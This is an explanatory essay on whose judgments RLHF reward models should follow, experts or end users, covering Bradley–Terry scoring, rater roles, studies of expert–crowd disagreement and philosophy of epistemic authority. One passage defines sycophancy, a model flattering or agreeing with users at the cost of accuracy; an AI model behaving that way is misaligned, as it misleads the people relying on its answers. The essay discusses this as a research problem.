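# Whether reward models should follow expert authority or end-user preference

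## What a reward model learns, and from whom

A reward model is a program that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train the reward model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The result depends on who judges the answers, because specialists in a subject and the people who ask the questions do not always prefer the same ones. A pharmacist might prefer a reply that covers every interaction between two drugs, while the patient who asked might prefer three plain sentences. When developers train one reward model for both, their choice of whom to hire as judges determines whose judgment the scores reflect, even if they never consider the question.

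### From comparisons to scores

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers one rater judged better, and fit a reward model to those labels. Finally, the language model answers a set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a machine can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers now also train on the result of that check, which needs no rater's opinion. Lambert describes RLHF's contribution as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

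A typical labelling screen shows a question and two answers, and the rater picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference afterwards. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic dropped the comparisons in which a rater had chosen the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally. Under that rule, the choice of a pharmacist who picks A because they are certain B would poison someone counts the same as that of a reader who picks B because its tone is somewhat friendlier.

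The reward model is usually a language model itself, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects that number to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learned simulations of an environment, still builds on this old formula.

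Training adjusts the scores until the observed labels are as probable as the model can make them. For a single pair of answers the outcome is easy to derive. Suppose raters pick A in a share p of the labels. The average training loss is then −p·log P − (1 − p)·log(1 − P), which is smallest when P equals p. Turning the formula around gives the gap:

r_A − r_B = log(p/(1 − p))

For this pair, the reward model learns what share of the labels favored A, and nothing else about the raters. Lambert states the underlying assumption that each answer has a single latent strength, which raters' choices reflect with some noise. The model therefore cannot distinguish two groups with steady, opposite opinions from one undecided group.

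### One score for two groups

In an invented example, experts prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and users prefer A 30% of the time. The developer pools labels from both groups.

| Labels from experts | All labels that favour A | Score gap (r_A − r_B) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | B |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | B |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | tie |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | A |
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 | A |

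A wins when experts supply half the labels (half of 80% plus half of 30% is 55%), ties when they supply 40%, and loses when they supply 20%. Opinions are the same in every row, so the hiring mix alone decides which answer gets the higher score. Someone who sees only the score cannot work out the mix, since a gap of +0.20 would also come from a pool in which experts and users both split 55 to 45.

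The last step of training can turn that slim majority into a much larger one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI system trained by RLHF. In the final step, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 was subtracted from the reward whenever the language model moved away from its starting behaviour. If we ignore the other terms tried in some versions, the language model that maximises this objective multiplies its starting odds of giving A rather than B by exp(gap/0.02). For a gap of 0.20, that is exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but 55% of the raters can still determine well over 55% of the answers.

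With more than two answers, pooling raters' preferences can favor an answer that most raters like less than another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the training data. Differences among raters are a main example. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters are users who rank answer X over Y over Z, and the other 40 are experts who rank Y over Z over X. Y wins with 140 points, against 120 for X and 40 for Z, although the 60 users prefer X to Y. The users could make X win by pretending to prefer Z to Y, which would give X 120 points, Z 100 and Y 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues note the general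 problem that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

In practice, the same pair seldom gets votes from many raters. To save money, OpenAI usually gave each InstructGPT comparison to only one of its contractors. The reward model pools judgments across similar questions as it generalises from one to the next. The result also depends on whether the question shows whose standard applies. Bai and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both sets could handle both, presumably because a request for help with a bank robbery looks different from a request for help with an essay. Similarly, if experts labelled all the medical questions and users all the travel questions, one score could serve both groups tolerably well. The problem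 arises when both groups judge the same drug question, because nothing in the text then shows which group gave which label.

### Designers, experts, crowds and users

Four parties can shape the labels. The designers write the instructions, choose the raters and decide edge cases. Expert raters have training or professional standing in the question's subject. Crowd raters work for pay, have no special training and judge answers to questions that someone else asked. End users ask the question and will act on the answer.

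Crowd raters and end users are different groups, though both are non-specialists. Most of the questions used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's interface, but about 40 contractors supplied the labels. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a contractor who reads only the question may misjudge what the user intended. They asked contractors to infer the intent as best they could, and to skip a question when the intent was very unclear or, generally, when they lacked the expertise. A crowd rater therefore stands in for the end user by guessing from a few lines of text what a stranger wanted. The rater can't see the setting in which the question arose and has no personal stake in the answer.

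Anthropic's crowdworkers were somewhat closer to real users. They wrote their own messages to the model and chose which reply would continue the conversation. But they were doing a paid task, and the designers did not expect much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. The resulting scores predicted the crowdworkers' choices well, but Bai and colleagues say that whether they also predict later users' choices depends on how well the crowdworkers represent those users.

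Two results from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT show that one set of contractors can replace another from the same vendors. Contractors who had supplied no training labels and passed no screening test preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the contractors whose labels had trained it. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. These results don't show what would have happened if the raters had been physicians or the customers who wrote the questions.

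(The customers add a complication of their own. Many were businesses or developers building products for other people, and Ouyang and colleagues note that such a customer may want users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which the users need not want at all.)

Lambert reports in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Many applications also gather preferences from ordinary users by showing them two replies side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies may train on these clicks, while others may use them only for measurement. The exact balance between human labels and labels from other AI models is not public.

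Lambert also raises a question, inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's developers, about whether the person who wrote a question should rate the answers. A stand-in rater who didn't write the question might help reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Three roles for a rater

A designer who knows who the raters are still needs a reason to listen to them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such reasons, each of which gives the rater a different role.

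In the role Coyne calls *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. A designer who thinks a label is wrong has no reason to keep it. In the role of *evidence*, a label helps show something independent of the designers, which may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's beliefs, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. A designer who disregards these labels is irrational, like someone who ignores a thermometer. In the role of *authority*, raters are entitled to decide, and their labels bind the designers whether or not the raters are more likely than the designers to be right.

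Evidence about facts corresponds to what philosophers call epistemic authority, which gives others a reason to *believe* what a person says because that person is more likely to be right. Authority here means practical authority, which gives others a reason to *do* what the person decides. On Coyne's account, raters acquire practical authority only as a random or representative sample of the population (a "mini-legislature"), and probably only if the designers consent to abide by the result.

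One objection is that raters can hardly have authority over the designers, who hire them and write the questions. Coyne replies that governments similarly set up independent agencies, which then make their own decisions or even supervise the government. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but a company that can dismiss its raters at short notice has not obviously set one up. Coyne also considers the objection that raters only provide evidence, since they judge whether an answer is harmful or helpful. He replies that many questions are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that a rater's judgment is better understood as settling the matter than as reporting on it.

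The role has consequences for the whole process of collecting labels. The table condenses those that Coyne draws.

| Role | Selecting raters | Instructing them | Checking the labels | Aggregating them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge | Ask which answer best fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement among raters | A yes-or-no verdict; disagreement is noise |
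| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Ask whether the answer is true, given what the rater knows | Measure agreement among raters | A yes-or-no verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Ask whether most people would find the answer offensive | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Percentages, which preserve the split |
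| Authority | A random, representative sample | Ask whether the system should be able to give this answer | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | A question of fairness; majority rule is one starting point |

Developers most easily go wrong in checking raters' work. They often treat agreement among raters as a mark of quality, which makes sense if the raters are all trying to hit the same target, whether a fact or the designers' opinion. But raters who represent a divided public should disagree, and a developer who removes the dissenters loses some of the disagreement the sample was meant to capture.

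In these terms, the argument for expert raters is mostly about evidence. End users are harder to classify. Their labels are evidence of what they wanted, which a crowd rater can only guess. They may also claim a say over answers that concern their own affairs. This is a kind of practical authority, but it differs from the kind Coyne describes, because his raters have standing as representatives of a population, while a woman asking about her own medication represents only herself.

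Coyne finds that one set of labels cannot serve as both extension and authority, because authority depends on the raters' independence. Designers suppress that independence when they choose raters who agree with them, calibrate them on worked examples and override them when they stray. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater cannot aim at both the designers' opinion and the truth when the two differ. The exception is a designer who wants raters to track some outside standard. Such a designer should pick raters who are good at tracking it, and their skill at predicting the designer's opinion no longer matters.

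Evidence and authority are the most plausible pair to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. But a rater who must both seek the truth and speak for constituents may find that the two tasks conflict, and Coyne grants that the combination doesn't provide a general recipe for the labelling process.

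### Two rater policies from 2022

Coyne tests the scheme on the two assistant papers from OpenAI and Anthropic. He classes InstructGPT as extension, and the hiring procedure supports this. OpenAI screened applicants on how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Researchers also graded applicants' replies to sensitive questions. Once hired, the contractors followed the researchers' instructions, and the researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The instructions put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness for training labels, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues state that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

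But that sentence comes from a longer list, which names the contractors' own preferences before the researchers' and then turns to the customers whose questions made up the data. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source. Since the researchers told contractors to work out what the user wanted, InstructGPT could arguably fall under Coyne's exception, as a case where the designers' own preference was to follow the user's. The hiring test still would not fit, because it measured agreement with the researchers, while the job required guessing what customers meant.

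Coyne reads the Anthropic paper as a case of labels used as evidence. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. From the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who supplied about 80% of the data at that stage, they kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, on the conjecture that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers by agreement, and when they later compared labels, the researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Such low agreement would be a serious failure for a project meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it is harder to interpret for one meant to gather independent evidence, because it does not show which side was right.

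Neither process is pure, and Coyne calls a process self-defeating when its features work against each other. He notes that OpenAI also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, which makes sense only if the company wanted their independent knowledge. At Anthropic, he objects to a Slack channel where, he says, staff and crowdworkers discussed hard cases, so that the designers' judgment diluted the workers'. This second example looks weak, because Bai and colleagues say the channel was there to make sure pay was fair and to let workers report problems.

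Coyne's complaint about vague instructions is stronger. OpenAI told contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and added several paragraphs on what each word covered. A contractor could still be unsure whether to judge by company policy, common opinion or personal conviction. If contractors resolve that doubt differently, they are answering different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation, and the reward model averages over their labels. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He proposes choosing the raters' role separately for each dimension of an answer.

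He worries most about misattribution, where a company doesn't run its labelling process the way it describes it. A company that says it deferred to experts, or to a representative public, appears to hand over some of the responsibility for harmful answers. But if it chose those people because they agreed with its own staff, and overruled them when they didn't, it kept control and should keep most of the responsibility.

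Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), published later the same year, describes a method that kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model's judgments, guided by written principles, for harmlessness. Someone must therefore choose who writes the principles. Coyne counts it as extension when the designers write them. In a later variant, a representative outside body writes them, which he thinks probably mixes authority with evidence.

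## How often experts and other raters disagree

The choice of raters would matter little if experts and everyone else usually picked the same answers. Checking this requires a dataset in which both groups judged the same pairs of answers and each choice is linked to its rater. Few public datasets qualify. Jha (2026) examined four in *Whose Gold?* and could use two.

### Two pairs of raters on the same answers

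MultiPref, the larger of the two datasets, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd raters and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale that allowed ties.

MultiPref's two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so any "expert verdict" on those comparisons depends on a tie-breaking rule. Jha tried several rules, and the share of comparisons on which experts and crowd raters chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. He therefore bases his main figures on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd raters. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other chose a winner.

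Jha calls 9.2% a floor, since unanimous comparisons are probably the easier ones. (The 2.5% comes from a rule that counts every split pair of raters as a tie. It leaves the same 265 or so reversals but divides them by all 10,461 comparisons.)

Some reversals would occur even if the two groups were identical. Suppose all four raters came from one population and each picked answer A 80% of the time. Each pair of raters would agree on A in 64% of cases and on B in 4%. Both pairs would be unanimous in 46% of cases (0.68 × 0.68) and would prefer opposite answers in 5.1% (2 × 0.64 × 0.04), so 11% of the unanimous comparisons would show a reversal. This isn't an estimate for MultiPref, because real comparisons vary in how lopsided they are. But it shows that 9.2% is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the reversal rate when each pair contains one expert and one crowd rater, which Jha doesn't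 report.

There is also some doubt about how expert MultiPref's experts were. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and that their level of education determined who counted as an expert. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts more specifically as holding a graduate degree in the relevant domain. But at least one MultiPref question, which asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, has no obviously relevant degree.

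The second dataset, MT-Bench, compares the people who built a benchmark with experts they recruited, which is closer to comparing designers with experts. On 246 unanimous cases, the two groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither dataset includes end users. Jha's paper is a single-author preprint, and he promises to release his code only once the paper is accepted.

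### Stable rankings, unstable labels

Expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of MultiPref's six models, and the choice of group didn't change the ranking on MT-Bench either. Averaging over thousands of comparisons largely cancels out disagreements in opposite directions.

Jha considers this weak evidence. Switching groups moved a model's win rate by up to 2.8 percentage points, and two neighbours in the ranking were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping places. He calculates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing rank. The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normally distributed, and six models are too few to test those assumptions properly.

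Reward models train on individual labels, and Jha conjectures that they inherit the disagreement between experts and other raters, though he did not train any. The effect should depend on the pattern of disagreement. If preferences were reversed at random, the gaps between the scores of different responses would mostly shrink. If experts consistently marked down a visible feature, such as a confident tone, the scores would change with the share of experts in the rater pool.

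He did test three automated judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. Two were from the Qwen family and one was from Google, and he ran them on samples of 2,500 comparisons. Swapping the order of the answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. Where the verdict stayed the same, the judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. On the measure he had chosen in advance, the gap was smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the confidence interval touched zero for two of the judges.

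The lean suggests that the groups differ by more than chance, since an outside judge should agree equally often with two interchangeable groups. Noisier expert labels could also produce it. Jha first favoured an explanation based on noise, then withdrew it because the more consistent judges leaned less. The judges may also have learned from crowd labels, but he couldn't test this. If they did, a developer who replaces raters with a model might still be following a crowd's judgments.

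### What the disputes are about

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five raters scored each answer. They counted a pair as divided when raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. After reading 100 divided pairs from each dataset, they drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their labels agreed moderately well. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

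| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, which the answers read differently | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
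| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |

Expertise helps with errors, which contribute to between a seventh and a quarter of the disputes. It helps much less in deciding whether a 356-word answer about necklaces is better than a 53-word one. It helps somewhat in judging how technical an answer should be, because that takes both an expert's knowledge of which details matter and the asker's knowledge of how much they can follow.

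The table probably understates errors, at least for specialist questions. Zhang and colleagues read the answers but did not ask the raters for their reasons. A disagreement over a mistake that only a pharmacist would notice could look to anyone else like a dispute about length. The counts also combine all raters, so they don't show whether experts and crowd raters disagree about different things than crowd raters do among themselves.

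### Whether a reward model registers a split

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favor one answer about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree, although an even split should give both answers the same score. This is partly because developers often reduce several votes to the majority's choice before training, which removes the difference between a three-to-one vote and a four-to-none vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also describes this practice as typical.

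Training on every individual label made the model less decisive in general. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average probability it gave the higher-scoring answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether small score gaps could identify sharply divided pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair; guessing would score 50%. The model trained on majority labels scored 46%, the one trained on all labels 44%, and two large published reward models 49% and 40%, so none did better than guessing.

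They had more success with a reward model that gives each answer a mean score and a spread, where a wide spread means people are likely to judge the answer differently. It reached 62% on MultiPref, which is better than guessing but far from reliable detection, and it predicted raters' choices as accurately as before.

Later work qualifies the finding without overturning it. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, confirm that a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares produces smaller gaps than one trained on majority labels. They also show why adding a spread may not help. In such a model the probability that a rater prefers A is

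P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where r is an answer's mean score, s its spread, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every score and every spread leaves each probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot fix the size of either. In their tests, a plain model of this kind did about as well as Bradley–Terry. (The version that Zhang and colleagues built also used the strength of each preference, with fixed cut-offs for "slight" and "significant", which pins down the scale.)

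Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, recording whether it meets a low and a high threshold for quality. Models trained this way on MultiPref picked the better answer in 78% to 82% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 72% for Bradley–Terry, but showed no such gain on a second benchmark. Other reward models and automated judges supplied the extra labels, so someone still has to decide whose idea of quality defines the thresholds. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* instead trains several reward models whose combined votes roughly match the split among raters. None of these methods records who voted which way, so they can't distinguish two experts disagreeing with two crowd raters from a split within both groups.

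### Trained readers and general readers of fiction

The contrast between groups is sharper in literary writing than in MultiPref. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. These writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In separate questions, they chose which passage was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

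In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The study reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, these odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time, which matches the study's own estimate. The same calculation gives the other shares below.

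| AI text | Question | Trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Closer to the author's style | 29% (ratio 0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted only | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Trained on the author's books | Closer to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Trained on the author's books | Better written | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

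Trained readers and general readers reached opposite judgments about the quality of prompted AI text. A reward model trained on the trained readers' labels would penalize prose that one trained on the general readers' labels would reward. When the AI passages changed, both groups preferred the AI text, general readers by a wider margin. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on both the passages and the raters, and a rate measured on one generation of language models may not hold for the next.

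The groups disagreed partly because they noticed or minded different things. Trained readers liked prompted passages less when an AI-detection program rated them more obviously machine-written, a pattern that was much weaker among general readers. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect among trained readers.

The trained readers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did about the quality of prompted text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained readers scored 0.41 and the general readers 0.08, so the general readers' 57% is an average over people who agreed on very little. The trained readers' higher agreement doesn't establish that they were more often right. They had been through similar programmes, and their agreement may come from a shared taste in prose, which they also had when they wrote the human passages.

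### Advice that lay people would act on

Legal advice can be judged on more than taste, because a court or council may later reject it. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected two sets of answers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Three lawyers, each a specialist in one of these fields, wrote one set, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other. UK residents recruited through Prolific then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

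In the first experiment, 50 people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 new participants also rated ChatGPT's advice higher, but by a smaller margin (7.08 against 6.82). Another 50 people saw a label naming the source, and the difference in their ratings wasn't significant (7.42 against 7.30). People may give lawyers more credit when they know the advice comes from one, but a rater comparing two unlabelled answers doesn't have that information.

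One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. The person might build a different fence depending on which answer they followed, and a lay reader has little basis for choosing between them.

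Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, and no lawyers rated it, so the study gives no rate of disagreement between lawyers and lay people. It does show that people without legal training can be slightly more willing to act on a chatbot's answer than on a specialist's. The reason is unclear, but ChatGPT's answers were shorter on average (124 words against 170) and harder to read by a standard formula, and the researchers suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality.

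### What a disagreement rate leaves open

Suppose experts and users chose opposite winners on 9% of questions about drug doses and 9% of questions about gifts. The disagreement about doses would be alarming if users were choosing dangerous ones, while the disagreement about gifts might only reflect different tastes. To tell which group is right, a researcher needs evidence beyond the labels, such as a fact check or a record of what happened to people who followed the advice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording or differing values as well as from mistakes.

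Some disagreements may arise because one or both raters have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a label can record a stable preference, a weak one that depends on how the question was asked, or none at all. Raters have to choose an answer even when they have no view. The high rate of disagreement between MultiPref's experts could reflect considered differences or many such choices, and the rate alone can't show which.

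Even if we knew which raters were right, we would still need to settle who should decide. Another of the legal questions came from a tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog and then pointed to a "no pets" clause. A property lawyer is more likely than the tenant to be right about whether a spoken promise can change a written lease, which is a matter of law. But it is up to the tenant to decide whether keeping the dog is worth a fight with the landlord, even if every lawyer in the rater pool would advise against it.

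## The case for following experts

The property lawyer's advantage over the tenant on matters of law, stated generally, gives an argument for taking preference labels from experts:

1. The question has a right answer.
2. Experts find that answer more often than users do.
3. Users cannot reliably spot the errors themselves.
4. So the label should follow the expert.

The first three lines are claims about particular questions and particular people, so the argument may succeed for drug doses and fail for gifts.

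### Right answers and the people who know them

The case for following experts applies to comparisons in which one answer is false, unsafe or missing something important and the other isn't. For example, a pharmacist is more likely than a patient to know whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain blood-pressure tablet, a question with a right answer. But whether the relief is worth a small risk to the kidneys depends partly on how much the patient minds the pain, which the pharmacist is no better placed to judge. There is also no error for an expert to catch when two answers are both correct and differ only in length or warmth.

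On one account, experts are right more often almost by definition. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs or fewer false ones about a subject than the vast majority of people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. An expert must also know a substantial number of truths, so knowing more than an ignorant majority is not enough. Goldman contrasts this with a reputational expert, someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, rightly or wrongly.

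Developers can only recruit experts by reputation, which in practice means by degrees, licences and job titles. The case for following experts therefore depends on the empirical claim that people with those credentials know more about the question at hand. A graduate degree makes that likely for a question in the same field, but is little evidence of it for an unrelated question, such as one about necklaces. Professional consensus can also be mistaken or self-protective, as when doctors recommend a test mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

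### Errors that a lay reader would have to notice

Developers would not need experts to pick out wrong answers if users could do it themselves. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) measured how common such answers are by putting 222 questions, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", to four chatbots in late 2024. Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, compared the answers with what a board-certified specialist would write. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic, with the other two chatbots in between. They marked between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers as unsafe, meaning a patient who acted on the answer could come to harm.

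These rates describe chatbots that are now out of date. Only one physician judged each question, so nobody knows how often a second physician would have agreed. "Problematic" also covered poor writing, which patients can judge for themselves, so the unsafe answers matter more here.

The physicians' instructions gave an example of a missing fact, in which a parent asks how to manage a child's fever and the answer doesn't mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. The answer may look complete to a parent, who would have to know this fact already to notice that it was missing. A false statement is easier to catch, because it may contradict something the reader already knows.

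Draelos and colleagues did not show the answers to patients, so their figures don't measure how many errors patients would have missed. The evidence from earlier studies is indirect. Lay readers in the study by Schneiders and colleagues were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on the lawyers', but nobody checked which advice was right. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken links, even though a click would have exposed them. That looks more like a lack of effort than of knowledge, and a user whose own health is at stake might try harder than a paid rater. The premise that users miss errors is most plausible for omissions and least plausible for mistakes that anyone can check in a minute.

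### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

Even if all three premises hold, people ordinarily weigh a better-informed opinion against their own instead of adopting it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason to go further, defending what he calls the service conception of what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by following their own judgment. Raz thus makes authority over what people do depend on getting things right, whereas Coyne's representative raters have it whether or not they are more likely to be right.

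Raz also argues that partial deference wastes the authority's advantage. Suppose a pharmacist is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a patient on 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 43 questions, with the pharmacist right on 34 and the patient on 9. A patient who always defers gets 85 right. A patient who follows their own opinion in a random half of the disagreements gets 72 or 73.

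In a 2012 book, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from actions to beliefs. Baril's review of the book, *Epistemic Authority*, sets out two of the account's conditions. Under *preemption*, the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons for or against believing it, instead of adding to them. Under *content-independence*, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it. My deference to an authority, which can even be a thermometer, is justified by my own careful judgment that I will do better by believing it than by working the matter out myself.

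Lackey (2018) explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that preemption does not erase a person's own reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may still know that she is late, but she doesn't weigh that against the law. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject must guess the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People guess green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

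Lackey rejects preemption. She thinks we should treat an expert as an adviser and weigh their word with our other evidence, as a jury weighs expert testimony. One of her objections concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that a patient would trust their belief in the physician's authority less than their own belief that the dose is too high. But the patient can recognize the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, which Lackey says "just sounds like weighing".

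She also answers the argument from track records. If an expert's word is strong enough to outweigh a layperson's other reasons every time, weighing it against those reasons gives the same results as letting it replace them. And some policies do better than complete deference, such as following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong. In the pharmacist example, a patient who could tell which 9 of the 43 disagreements the pharmacist had got wrong would get 94 questions right instead of 85. Overruling the pharmacist helps whenever the patient is right more than half the times they do it. A patient who remembers an allergy that the pharmacist never heard about could well be right that often, while one with a vague feeling about a drug probably would not be.

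Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people might still have towards experts if they reject preemption.

### Replacing labels or weighting them

For a reward model, preemption would mean deleting the user's label whenever an expert has labelled the same comparison. Lackey's view would mean keeping both labels and weighting the expert's more heavily.

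Deleting user labels runs into some of the problems Lackey raises about authority. She asks what a layperson should believe when two authorities contradict each other, since the layperson can't weigh either opinion. A developer who accepts only expert labels often faces that problem, given how often MultiPref's experts disagreed. Lackey also warns that people who rely entirely on an authority stop gathering evidence and have little to fall back on if the authority proves unreliable. Likewise, a developer who deletes user labels loses one way to correct mistakes common among the experts.

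Agreement between the two groups is also informative. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that preemption gives especially problematic results when the layperson and the authority already agree. In the pharmacist example, the pharmacist and the patient agree on 57 questions and are right on 51 of them (89%). If the developer discarded the patient's opinion, they would have 85% confidence on every question and could not tell these more reliable answers from the disputed ones.

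Lackey thinks a good adviser gives reasons. She describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer solely because a colleague said so. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer any questions about it. Preference labels have the same problem, because they record a choice without the reasons for it. But users see the chatbot's answer, not the label, and that answer can include reasons and remains open to question. A developer can therefore defer completely to experts during training without expecting users to defer to the chatbot.

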